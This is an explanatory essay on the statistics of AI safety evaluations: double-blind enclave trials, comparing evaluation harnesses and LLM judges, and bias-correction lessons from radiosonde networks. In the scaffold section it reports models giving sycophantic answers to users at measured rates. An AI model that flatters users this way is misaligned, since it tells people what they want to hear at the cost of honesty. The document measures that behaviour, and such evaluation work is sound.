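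In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial of a technical method that lets an evaluator and a developer keep their material secret from each other. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The test runs in a *secure enclave*, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory, so that even the company operating the machine should not be able to read it. The chips also sign a fingerprint of the running software. Both sides check the fingerprint, upload their material and approve the code. The enclave then runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

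An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK institute, had used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. The new trial used a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the two evaluators were the nonprofit AVERI, which used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, and Singapore's institute, which used its own.

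*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The technical report by Trask and colleagues is more cautious. The evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code because some of it was proprietary, and AVERI accepted this. Google's own service also checked the signed fingerprint. The design protects the evaluator as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude, but Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner. The evaluators therefore had to trust Google more than the method ideally requires, though less than if they had sent it the prompts.

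A joint run would complicate the arrangement because the harness may be secret too. With two closed models and five harnesses, the owners of the model, the harness and the items would have to approve the code for each of ten combinations. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck even with only two parties. The trial also ran on a single graphics processor, and the largest models would need many enclaves working together. An organiser might reasonably start with ordinary contracts for the closed models and reserve the enclave for the hazardous items.

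Those items include requests for help with biological weapons. UK AISI summarises the Canadian institute's argument that evaluators should be open about their methods but withhold dangerous datasets. In the plan above, the host would run the 50 hazardous items on all five harnesses itself and publish the categories, the scoring rule and the totals. Fifty items can reveal only large effects, because with three attempts each and an unsafe rate of 5%, the difference between two harnesses on one model has a standard uncertainty of up to 2.5 percentage points.

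The organiser could also leave these items out, since harmless items reveal a broken parser or a short token limit just as well. But harmless items may not reveal a judge's errors, because a judge that recognises a violent threat could still be wrong about whether a set of laboratory instructions would work.

Secrecy also makes bugs harder to find. The institutes in the 2024 pilot found out why Singapore's score was low by reading one another's transcripts, which they could not have done if an enclave had released only totals. The host should therefore run the hazardous items last, after the laboratories have debugged their harnesses on the 450 items they can discuss openly.

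## Telling a systematic difference from noise

Harnesses that test the same models will produce different scores even if they are equally strict, because a model's answers vary between runs and every test uses a limited set of items. An organiser who attributes every gap to the harnesses will send engineers to look for bugs that do not exist. The organiser therefore has to compare each gap with those that chance alone would produce.

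### The consistency test

To judge whether two measurements agree, GRUAN scientists divide the gap between them by their combined uncertainty, √(*u*₁² + *u*₂²). The 2022 campaign's software calculates the same ratio, *k*. Immler and colleagues (2010) proposed calling the difference significant when *k* exceeds 2. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, chance alone produces a *k* above 2 about 4.5% of the time and above 3 only 0.27% of the time. *Reply to RC1*, written to referees by the team that made the Japanese paired flights, explains how the team used the four grades that Immler and colleagues built on this test.

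| Gap divided by combined uncertainty | Grade | How often chance alone gives this |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | Consistent | 68% |
| 1 to 2 | In agreement | 27% |
| 2 to 3 | Significantly different | 4.3% |
| Over 3 | Inconsistent | 0.27% |

Testing single readings can miss a small constant error. Suppose one radiosonde reads 0.1 K too low and the difference between two readings has a standard uncertainty of 0.2 K. About 93% of the readings would pass at *k* = 2, compared with 95.5% if the radiosonde had no error. The mean difference over 30 flights has an uncertainty of only 0.037 K, so the same 0.1 K error is 2.7 times the uncertainty and exceeds the *k* = 2 limit. The Japanese team therefore averaged the differences over all flights as well as testing single readings. One referee asked the team to discuss separately the errors that flights share, because averaging does not reduce them.

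### Two scores from the 2024 pilot

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the British and US institutes obtained scores of 94.8 ± 0.6% and 96.4 ± 0.5% on the maths benchmark GSM8K in their joint pilot. The gap of 1.6 points is 2.05 times the combined uncertainty, √(0.6² + 0.5²) = 0.78, so the scores count as significantly different.

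That calculation assumes that ± means one standard uncertainty, which we can confirm from the number of questions in the test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard uncertainty of a share *p* of *n* independent questions as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, this is 0.61 points for the British score and 0.51 for the American one, and both match the ± values after rounding. But with these less rounded figures the ratio falls to 2.00, so the verdict depends on the second decimal place.

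The formula for the combined uncertainty is also wrong for this case, because it assumes independent errors and both institutes used the same questions. If GSM8K happens to contain more hard questions than a typical set of school maths problems, both scores are too low, and most of that error cancels in the difference. A *paired* test allows for this by comparing the two results question by question. Questions that both harnesses scored as right, or both as wrong, do not contribute to the gap. If only the US harness scored *b* questions as right and only the British one scored *c* as right, the ratio is approximately

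$$\frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

This is the McNemar test. A gap of 1.6 points is about 21 questions, so *b* − *c* ≈ 21, but the ratio also depends on the total number of disagreements.

| Questions with different results | Only US right | Only UK right | Uncertainty of the gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 23 | 2 | 0.38 | 4.2 |
| 51 | 36 | 15 | 0.54 | 2.9 |
| 111 | 66 | 45 | 0.80 | 2.0 |

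The bottom row shows the ratio to expect if the two sets of mistakes were unrelated, which is the same ratio the unpaired formula gives. Since both institutes tested the same model, its mistakes probably overlapped, and the true ratio is probably higher. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the paired uncertainty of a gap is usually close to the uncertainty of a single score. If that also holds for two harnesses, the ratio is about 3 and the difference is probably real. One possible cause is the set of worked examples, which only Singapore and the US had in common.

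A difference between the two harnesses can be real for these 1,319 questions or for all questions like them. If each harness gave the same results every time it was run, the gap of 21 questions would be exact for this test, and only its size on other questions would be uncertain. NIST's *New Report* on evaluation statistics notes that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population of similar questions. An organiser looking for a bug needs only a difference on the benchmark's own questions, and can look for the cause in the questions where the harnesses disagree.

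The reading benchmark SQuAD 2.0 gives a clearer result. The British score was 73.3 ± 0.4 and the American one 82.7 ± 0.3, a gap of 9.4 points, which is about 19 times the combined uncertainty of 0.5. Correlated errors could not explain this gap, since even in the worst case the combined uncertainty would be 0.7 and the ratio 13. SQuAD also has several questions about each passage, which makes the stated uncertainties too small. Miller found that allowing for this roughly tripled the uncertainty on DROP, a similar benchmark. Tripling it here would still leave a ratio of about 6. The institutes used different prompts, so a real difference is unsurprising.

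### Separating model, harness and interaction

Five harnesses and six models give 30 scores, too many to interpret pair by pair. Analysts instead split each score into parts:

$$y_{mh} = \mu + M_m + H_h + I_{mh} + e_{mh}$$

μ is the mean of all the scores. *M* is a model's average difference from that mean, and *H* is the same for a harness. *I* is the interaction, the extra effect of one harness on one model, and *e* is noise. The table below gives invented unsafe rates in percent, each averaged over two complete runs.

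| Model | Harness A | Harness B | Harness C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Q | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| R | 12 | 13 | 23 | 16 |
| Mean | 8 | 9 | 13 | 10 |

The overall mean is 10. Subtracting it from the row means gives model effects of −5, −1 and +6, and subtracting it from the column means gives harness effects of −2, −1 and +3. Without an interaction, model R in harness C would score 10 + 6 + 3 = 19. It scores 23, so the interaction is +4.

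The same arithmetic gives model P an interaction of −2 in harness C, although nothing unusual happened to P. R's high score raised the average for C, which makes the other models look low there. Comparing the raw differences is safer. From A to C, the rates for P and Q each rise by 2 points, and the rate for R rises by 11.

Repeat runs show whether the +4 interaction could be noise. Suppose a single run has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the average of two runs has an uncertainty of 1.0. In a three-by-three table, an interaction estimate has two-thirds of that uncertainty, or 0.67, and +4 is six times as large. With only one run per cell, nobody could separate the interaction from the noise. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) splits the scores that seven language models gave to the same texts into components, including a residual for disagreement specific to one model and one text.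 Without repeated scores, such a residual also includes noise.

The harnesses in the table differ more in how they treat particular models than in their general strictness, though three harnesses allow only a rough estimate. The squares of the nine interactions add up to 36. Dividing by 4, the number of interactions that can vary freely once the row and column means are fixed, gives a variance of 9. Noise alone would give about 1, so the interaction has a variance of about 8, or a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The three harness effects have a variance of 7. Interaction and noise account for 9/3 = 3 of that, which leaves 4, or a standard deviation of 2.0 points.

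The uncertainty is larger if an organiser wants an offset for models outside the test. The differences between A and C are 2, 2 and 11 points, which average 5 with a standard uncertainty of 3. Reducing that uncertainty would require testing more models. Running more items would barely help, because the uncertainty comes from how much the difference between A and C varies from model to model.

A small average effect can also hide large interactions. In Gringras's main study, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Yet on the sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold caused large shifts in opposite directions in Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4.

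Some interactions arise only from the scale used to compare rates. If a harness doubles the odds of an unsafe answer for every model, a rate of 2% becomes 3.9% and a rate of 30% becomes 46%, so its effect appears to vary widely between models when measured in percentage points. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses generalized linear mixed models, which can work in odds and include separate terms for the items. In the invented table, moving from A to C multiplies the odds by 1.5 for P, 1.3 for Q and 2.2 for R, so R is still an exception, but a less extreme one than in percentage points.

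*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* used 141 prompt–answer pairs from *AILuminate* to measure the error that comes from the judges, which adding more items cannot reduce. The choice among three judges and its interactions with items and prompts accounted for 73% of the variance of the average score, while prompt wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%. In the paper's safety and ideology examples, conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. *CyclicJudge* (2026) also found that differences between judges accounted for most of the variance, over 94% on one chat benchmark when a single judge scored it.

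### Repeatability and reproducibility

Laboratories that test materials have separate terms for the same two kinds of spread. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) defines *repeatability* as the agreement between results that one operator obtains with the same method and equipment, on identical items, within a short time. *Reproducibility* is the agreement between results from different laboratories, operators and equipment. The standard models each result as the sum of a general mean, a component for the laboratory and a random error.

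In the invented table, the repeatability standard deviation is 1.4 points, the spread between single runs of the same harness. The reproducibility standard deviation is 3.7 points, the square root of the summed variances for harness, interaction and run (4 + 8 + 2 = 14). Two results should differ by less than 2.8 times the relevant standard deviation 95% of the time. That limit is 3.9 points for two runs of the same harness and 10.4 points for runs of two different harnesses, so a gap of 6 points would be a warning in the first case but ordinary in the second.

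ISO's definition of reproducibility requires every laboratory to use the same method, so it doesn't cover comparisons in which laboratories use their own harnesses. JCGM's wider definition allows different procedures. The results of a joint run should include both the spread when every laboratory uses the common harness, which corresponds to ISO's definition, and the spread when each uses its own, which corresponds to JCGM's.

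Experience in chemistry suggests that the second figure will be larger than participants expect. Toman and Possolo (2009) note in *Laboratory Effects Models for Interlaboratory Comparisons* that results often differ between laboratories by substantially more than the laboratories' stated uncertainties.

### How many items

Suppose an organiser wants to detect that one harness reports an unsafe rate of 10% and another 12%. The usual design has 80% *power*, meaning that it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five, and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. Miller's formula for the number of items is then

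$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the difference to be detected, here 0.02, and *V* is the variance of the difference on a single item. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen false-alarm risk and power.

If each harness uses its own items, *V* = 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.196, and each needs about 3,800 items. If they use the same items, *V* is the fraction of items on which they disagree, minus δ². If they disagree on 6% of items, *V* is 0.0596 and they need about 1,200 items.

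| Share of items on which the harnesses disagree | Shared items needed |
|---|---|
| 3% | 580 |
| 6% | 1,170 |
| 10% | 1,950 |
| 19.6% | 3,840 |

*Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, a medical paper, gives a formula for the possible range of disagreement. The minimum is 2%, the difference between the rates. Disagreement reaches 19.6% if the harnesses agree no more often than chance, in which case running them on the same items gives no more precise a comparison than running them on separate items.

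A trial run of 20 items on six models gives 120 comparisons between two harnesses, enough for a first estimate of how often they disagree. If they disagree on 6%, the standard uncertainty of that rate is about 2 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell whether the main run needs closer to 600 or 2,000 items. The 350 ordinary items in the plan for five harnesses would be enough to reliably detect a gap of about 2.8 points between two harnesses on one model, since the standard uncertainty of that gap was up to 1.0 point.

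Repeating each item also helps, especially when answers vary a lot between runs. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Wang found that variation between answers to the same question usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions did, so averaging over repeats could reduce the noise substantially. However, Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, and safety tests may behave differently.

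Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers, because the model behaves differently at the new setting. Lowering it may also increase the variation between questions, since a question that the model gets right 60% of the time could become one it always gets right, and one at 40% could become one it always gets wrong.

### Rare behaviours

The number of items needed grows quickly when the unsafe behaviour is rare. Telling an unsafe-answer rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes about 23,500 independent items per harness. If 1,000 independent attempts produce no unsafe answers, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence.

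With few failures, even a large ratio can arise by chance. Suppose two harnesses run the same 1,000 items, and harness A alone flags one answer while harness B alone flags six. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 12.5% of the time. That figure comes from the exact McNemar test, which is overly cautious. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the *mid-p* variant detects real differences more often. Here it gives 7%, which is still not convincing evidence of a systematic difference.

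The judge's false alarms can also outnumber the real failures. If 10 of 10,000 answers are unsafe and the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of the safe ones, it reports about 60 failures, 50 of them false. A harness whose judge wrongly flags 0.2% of the safe answers would report about 30 failures for the same set. For rare behaviours, people should therefore check every flagged answer and a sample of the rest. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a paper by Feng and others for a way to calibrate an imperfect judge when certifying that a failure rate is below a set limit.

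### Related items

All these calculations assume that each item adds independent information. If an organiser writes 100 scenarios and words each in five ways, the 500 items are not independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between wordings of the same scenario, the variance of the average is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large as for 500 independent items, so the average is only as precise as one from about 167 independent items.

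Miller gives a formula for *clustered* standard errors, which adds the products of the deviations within each group to the usual variance. On results from Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error was 1.1 times the usual one for the reading benchmark RACE-H, 1.9 times for MGSM, which has the same maths problems in several languages, and 3.05 times for DROP. To compare harnesses, the analyst applies the formula to the difference on each item. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* instead resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases.

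Repeated attempts at an item are related in the same way, so three attempts at each of 500 items do not give 1,500 independent results. An analyst should average the attempts for each item first. The Python library *evalci* (2026) handles pairing and clustering for the output of common evaluation harnesses.

### Many comparisons

Comparing four laboratories' harnesses with a common one on six models takes 24 tests. Even if none of the harnesses differed, a threshold of *k* = 2 would produce about one false alarm on average. The analyst can divide the 5% risk by the number of tests, which raises the threshold to about 3.1, but keeping the same power then requires roughly twice as many items. Alternatively, the analyst can first test the whole table for any harness effect or interaction, and examine single cells only if there is one.

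Radiosonde researchers have the same problem with profiles, which contain thousands of readings. The Japanese team graded each layer of the atmosphere by the 95th percentile of the grades within it. A layer can count as "in agreement" with up to 5% of its readings beyond *k* = 2, about the share expected by chance.

In a joint run, the analyst can check the false-alarm rate by comparing separate runs of one harness on the same model. About 4.5% of these comparisons should exceed *k* = 2. If 20% do, the stated uncertainties are too small, perhaps because the analyst treated related items as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes such a test, with two samples from the same model.

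### Showing that two harnesses agree

A gap below *k* = 2 does not prove that two harnesses are equivalent, because a small test can miss a large difference. To show equivalence, the organiser sets in advance the largest gap that would not matter (Gringras used 2 points), then checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within that margin.

Suppose the measured gap is 0.5 points with a standard uncertainty of 1.0. The 90% interval runs from −1.1 to 2.1, so the test shows neither a difference nor equivalence. If adding items reduces the uncertainty to 0.7 and the gap stays the same, the interval narrows to between −0.7 and 1.7, and the harnesses count as equivalent for that model.

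## Correcting results after a comparison

When a comparison shows a real difference between two instruments, their users can repair the faulty one, adjust its results, or report the two sets of results separately.

When possible, the best correction is to find the defect and remove it. Once the institutes in the 2024 pilot had fixed the problems with Singapore's answer parser and output limit, Singapore's GSM8K score needed no further correction. Evaluators can also correct old results if they kept the raw data, for example by running a fixed parser over last year's transcripts. Weather services rarely have that option. *Improving quality of global upper-air data with the GCOS Reference Upper-Air Network* (Madonna, Tramutola and colleagues, 2024) says that reprocessing the raw data would be ideal but that stations have often not preserved them.

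Adjustment suits results that nobody can repeat and errors that nobody can remove, such as the sun's heating of a thermometer. It works only if the error in those results was the same as the error measured in the comparison. Reporting scores separately is right when two harnesses make a model behave differently, since both scores are then correct. It is also safer when an error varies too much to predict.

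### ECMWF's correction for forecasting

The European forecasting centre ECMWF receives readings from many radiosonde types that never fly on the same balloon. It can compare them all with its own short-range forecast, which gives a temperature and humidity for every station and height. The forecast has errors too. Ingleby (2025), in *Diagnostics of radiosonde uncertainties*, found that in the winter of 2016–17 it was up to about 0.7 K too cold in the lower stratosphere outside the tropics, though that bias has roughly halved since.

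To separate the two errors, ECMWF takes night-time readings from Vaisala's RS92 and RS41, which are free of solar heating, as the standard. In outline, the estimated error of type X is

$$b_X = \overline{(O-F)}_X - \overline{(O-F)}_{\text{Vaisala, night}}$$

where *O* is a reading, *F* the forecast for the same place and time, and the bar an average over many flights. If type X reads 0.9 K above the forecast on average and the Vaisala radiosondes read 0.6 K above it, type X is 0.3 K too warm, and ECMWF would subtract that amount.

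The calculation is valid only if the forecast has the same error at both groups of stations. Suppose every radiosonde is perfect, but the forecast is 0.7 K too cold over the Vaisala stations and 0.2 K too cold over the others. Type X then appears to read 0.5 K too low, and the correction adds a 0.5 K error to good data.

The standard used for the correction must also be accurate. In a GPS comparison, Wang and Zhang found that the RS92 was about 5% too dry at night, so an accurate humidity sensor would look too moist beside it. A correction for a whole type also doesn't remove the errors of individual radiosondes. Ingleby found small correlations between temperature differences at different heights, and the simplest explanation is that each radiosonde has its own slight calibration offset.

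ECMWF's temperature corrections are generally small, which limits the damage if an assumption fails. When wind directions are biased, ECMWF instead temporarily rejects the data and informs the provider, who can then repair the fault.

### RHARM's adjustment of old records

Climate researchers need to adjust readings from decades ago, often without knowing which instrument took them. RHARM, short for Radiosounding HARMonization, is a dataset of adjusted temperature, humidity and wind records from 697 stations, starting in 1978. Its developers used three methods, depending on how much they knew about the instrument.

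For RS92 flights since 2004, the developers imitated GRUAN's processing. They used Vaisala's published tables to remove its correction for sunlight, then subtracted the average of Vaisala's and GRUAN's corrections, as GRUAN does. They then added the mean night-time difference that remained between archived and GRUAN profiles at six GRUAN stations. The archive generally lacks the time of each reading, so they assumed that every balloon climbs at 5 metres a second. For a balloon that climbs at 4 metres a second, GRUAN's formula gives about 0.12 K more heating at 10 hPa in typical sunlight, and half of that would remain as an error after the averaging.

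Most other types had no GRUAN product that the developers could use. For ten of them, the developers corrected each type by its mean difference from the RS92 on shared balloons at Yangjiang in 2010, after adjusting those RS92s as above. For humidity, they scaled by a ratio instead of subtracting a difference. A few types had flown with the RS92 too rarely, so the developers used the German Graw radiosonde to link them to it. Russian manufacturers had not gone to Yangjiang, and RHARM cannot adjust the main type flown in Siberia.

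Before 2004 the method is statistical. A program smooths each station's record and works backwards from the newest readings, looking for jumps with a running total called CUSUM:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \bar{x} - k)$$

Here *x* is the smoothed reading, *x̄* is its average over the whole record, and *k* is an allowance for small fluctuations, set at 0.1 standard deviations. The program marks a break when the total passes 0.4 standard deviations. If the readings jump to 0.3 standard deviations above average, the total rises to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, so the program marks a break at the third reading. A second total detects downward jumps in the same way. The program then extends the trend of the newer data back over the older segment and shifts that segment until its average matches the extended trend's.

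These adjustments can change estimated warming trends substantially. At 300 hPa in the tropics, the unadjusted archive shows warming of 0.17 K per decade from 1979 to 2018, while the adjusted RHARM data show 0.25 K per decade. The ERA5 reconstruction gives 0.20 K per decade, which lies between the two and so does not show which is better.

### Where the adjustments can go wrong

The Yangjiang differences come from one site in one July, but RHARM applies them at stations worldwide. At the end of 2010, Vaisala also updated its software, adding a time-lag correction for humidity and improving its correction for sunlight. Weather services adopted the new version at different times, and Germany and Britain did so only in 2015. The developers lacked the records to account for this, so the same adjustment probably suits some RS92 stations better than others.

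The statistical step assumes that the real climate followed the extended trend. If the air was 0.3 K warmer than that trend during an old segment, the program removes the difference as an instrument error. It also treats two successive jumps in the same direction as one. The dates of the breaks give some reason for caution, because a new radiosonde usually changes the readings at several heights on the same day, yet only about 60% of the temperature and humidity breaks at neighbouring heights fell within a year of each other. Perfect agreement was unlikely, though, since some errors affect only certain heights.

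Successful adjustment should make temperature trends at stations in the same region more similar. At 300 hPa, the spread shrank slightly in the northern hemisphere and the tropics. In the southern hemisphere it grew from 0.32 to 0.37 K per decade, mainly because the Australian stations differed from the rest.

Madonna and colleagues report that RHARM's average temperatures now lie within 0.05 K of GRUAN's at every height. The developers had used GRUAN data to calculate the adjustment, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with independent data would be. At least two of the stations in the comparison, Lindenberg and Ny-Ålesund, were among the six that supplied the night-time differences. Individual flights also vary much more than the average. The middle half of the differences spans up to 0.5 K at altitudes below the 200 hPa level and up to 1 K at higher altitudes.

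In an earlier project, *Completing Instrument Metadata and Adjusting Biases in the Radiosonde Record*, Schroeder adjusted archives without a reference network. The project treated a station's switch from one radiosonde type to another as an unplanned comparison, and linked these comparisons in chains that connected every type to an average of certain American and Vaisala models. Each link adds uncertainty, so if every link is independently uncertain by 0.1 K, a chain of three is uncertain by about 0.17 K. Schroeder declined to call the results corrections, because nobody knows the true state of the atmosphere.

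Japanese radiosondes had no clear link to the others, so Schroeder assumed the latest model was equivalent to the American one. If that was wrong, all the Japanese readings are off by about the same amount. This would distort a comparison with Korea but hardly affect the Japanese trend.

Schroeder's advice on choosing comparisons applies equally to AI harnesses. An analyst who estimates an offset only from the stations with the largest jumps will overcorrect the others. If the difference between two radiosonde types varies between stations in similar climates, the analyst has overlooked a factor such as cloud, mixed up two versions of an instrument, or misidentified an instrument.

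### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A judge's errors are easier to correct than most, because it is clear how they enter the score. Let θ be the true share of unsafe answers. The judge's *sensitivity*, Se, is the share of unsafe answers that it flags, and its *specificity*, Sp, is the share of safe answers that it passes. The rate *p* that it reports consists of the unsafe answers it catches and the safe ones it wrongly flags:

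$$p = \theta\,Se + (1-\theta)(1-Sp)$$

Collecting the terms in θ gives *p* = θ(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), and therefore

$$\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposed it for language models that act as judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives its behaviour in large samples. The denominator, known as Youden's *J*, must not be zero. A judge that flags 30% of unsafe answers and 30% of safe ones has a *J* of zero, so its reports contain no information about the true rate of unsafe answers.

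Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are unsafe, and two laboratories judge the same answers.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Unsafe answers caught | 90 | 70 |
| Safe answers wrongly flagged | 18 | 90 |
| Reported rate | 10.8% | 16.0% |
| Corrected rate | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Standard uncertainty, reported | 1.0 points | 1.2 points |
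| Standard uncertainty, corrected | 1.4 points | 3.3 points |

For judge A the corrected value is (0.108 + 0.98 − 1)/0.88 = 0.10, and for judge B it is (0.16 + 0.90 − 1)/0.60 = 0.10.

Subtracting the 5.2-point gap between the judges would have worked here too, but not for models with a different true rate. At a true rate of 30%, the measured rate is 28.4% with judge A and 28.0% with judge B, so the gap is only 0.4 points even though neither judge has changed.

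### The cost in uncertainty

The last row of the table assumes that experts have labelled 300 unsafe and 300 safe transcripts to measure each judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right]$$

where *n* is the number of answers judged, *m*₀ the number of safe transcripts that the experts labelled and *m*₁ the number of unsafe ones. The three terms come from the limited number of answers, the doubt about specificity and the doubt about sensitivity. Dividing by *J*² magnifies all of them, which is why judge B does so much worse.

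When most answers are safe, uncertainty about specificity matters far more than uncertainty about sensitivity. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the experts' time gives judge B about three safe transcripts for every unsafe one. With 450 safe and 150 unsafe transcripts, the uncertainty falls from 3.3 to 2.9 points. An organiser who mainly wants to know how many unsafe answers a judge misses would divide the transcripts differently.

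Judging more answers reduces the uncertainty only up to a point. With the original 300 expert-labelled answers of each kind, judge B's corrected rate would be uncertain by at least 2.6 points, however many answers it scored. If the experts instead labelled 600 randomly chosen answers and the organiser ignored the judge, the uncertainty would be 1.2 points. Judge A's corrected rate would be uncertain by only 0.8 points, but only if it scored many thousands of answers.

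Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge beats human labels alone. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on safe and unsafe answers has to be right about 96% of the time if 5% of answers are unsafe. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

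The method removes bias when its assumptions hold. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, using a judge with error rates of 10% and 30%, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, whereas intervals from uncorrected scores nearly always missed it. On real Chatbot Arena data, the correction reduced the average bias for all six models tested, though the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

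### When a judge's errors differ between models

The estimator assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is actually unsafe. If they also depend on which model wrote it, one pair of error rates cannot correct every model's results. OpenAI's jailbreak grader had this problem, as its mistakes affected Claude more often.

Suppose judge B wrongly flags 10% of the first model's safe answers but 16% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes longer warnings. Both models give unsafe answers 10% of the time. Judge B flags 16.0% of the first model's answers and 21.4% of the second's, and correcting both figures with the first model's error rates gives 10.0% and 19.0%. The correction widens the false gap from 5.4 points to 9.0 because it divides the gap by *J*, which is 0.6.

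Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case in biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The judge had a *J* of 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Correcting the scores with shared error rates widened the gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. Using separate error rates for each model gave a difference close to zero, but the interval was more than 100 points wide.

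A method called PPI++ did better. It averages the experts' labels for a sample of one model's answers, then adjusts that average according to how the judge's scores for the sample differ from its scores for all the answers. If the judge is poor, the method gives the adjustment little weight. In the biology test it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, with an interval from 6 to 24 that excluded the true difference.

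Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between them before trusting a shared correction. A large difference is a clear warning, but a shared correction can still mislead when the difference is small. On maths questions, the interval for the difference in *J* included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind. These tests concern right and wrong answers, so the errors may differ in size for safety evaluations, but the same arithmetic applies.

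The two methods also need different samples. PPI++ needs labelled answers that are representative of the model being tested. Lee and colleagues show that its simpler predecessor becomes biased when the true rate in the sample differs from the model's. The Rogan–Gladen estimator can use a sample with extra unsafe answers, provided the judge's error rates stay the same.

Using separate error rates for each model in a joint run makes the corrected results less certain, because each pair of rates is estimated from fewer labelled transcripts. If 600 labelled transcripts, half of them unsafe, cover six models equally, each model has 50 safe and 50 unsafe transcripts. With 350 ordinary items and one attempt at each, judge A's corrected rate would be uncertain by about 2.8 percentage points at a true rate of 10%, compared with 2.1 if all six models could share one pair of error rates. The organiser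 should accept the extra uncertainty at least until the judge has been shown to be equally accurate for every model.

### Why one offset per harness can fail

Differences in behaviour are harder to correct than judging errors, because there is usually no formula for them. Subtracting the average difference between two harnesses can leave large errors in individual models' scores. On the sycophancy questions, Gringras found that map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Subtracting the mean change of +1.0 from the map-reduce scores leaves Claude 17.8 points below its score under direct prompting and Llama 17.8 points above.

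The offset still fails as a correction when it is averaged over more models. In the table below, each model's offset is the mean change of the other four, as an organiser would have to calculate it for a model that had run only under map-reduce.

| Model | Change under map-reduce | Offset from the other four | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −16.8 | +4.8 | 21.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −4.2 | +1.6 | 5.8 |
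| Mistral Large 2 | +1.2 | +0.3 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | +3.3 | −0.3 | 3.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +18.8 | −4.1 | 22.9 |

Without any correction the average error is 8.9 points, and with it the average is 11.0. Only Mistral's score improves.

Gringras looked for a mechanism that might explain the pattern. Map-reduce sometimes copies the user's opinions into the sub-questions. Models gave sycophantic answers in 74.6% of cases where the sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, and in 60.3% of the others. Claude's sub-questions mentioned them about half the time and Llama's about a quarter of the time. But DeepSeek's mentioned them most often, and its score fell by only 4.2 points. The analysis was exploratory and relied on keyword searches, so it can guide further tests but cannot yet be used to correct results.

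The same caution applies to scoring. When GPT-5.2 rescored 200 of the study's answers, the overall safe rate differed from the original by 4.5 points. Gringras warns against subtracting that figure from the open-ended scores, which came from different answers scored under different instructions.

### What a correction needs

A correction is defensible if it rests on a known mechanism. The judge formula rests on one, so it works at any unsafe rate as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. GRUAN's correction for sunlight also rests on one, within the conditions the laboratory tested.

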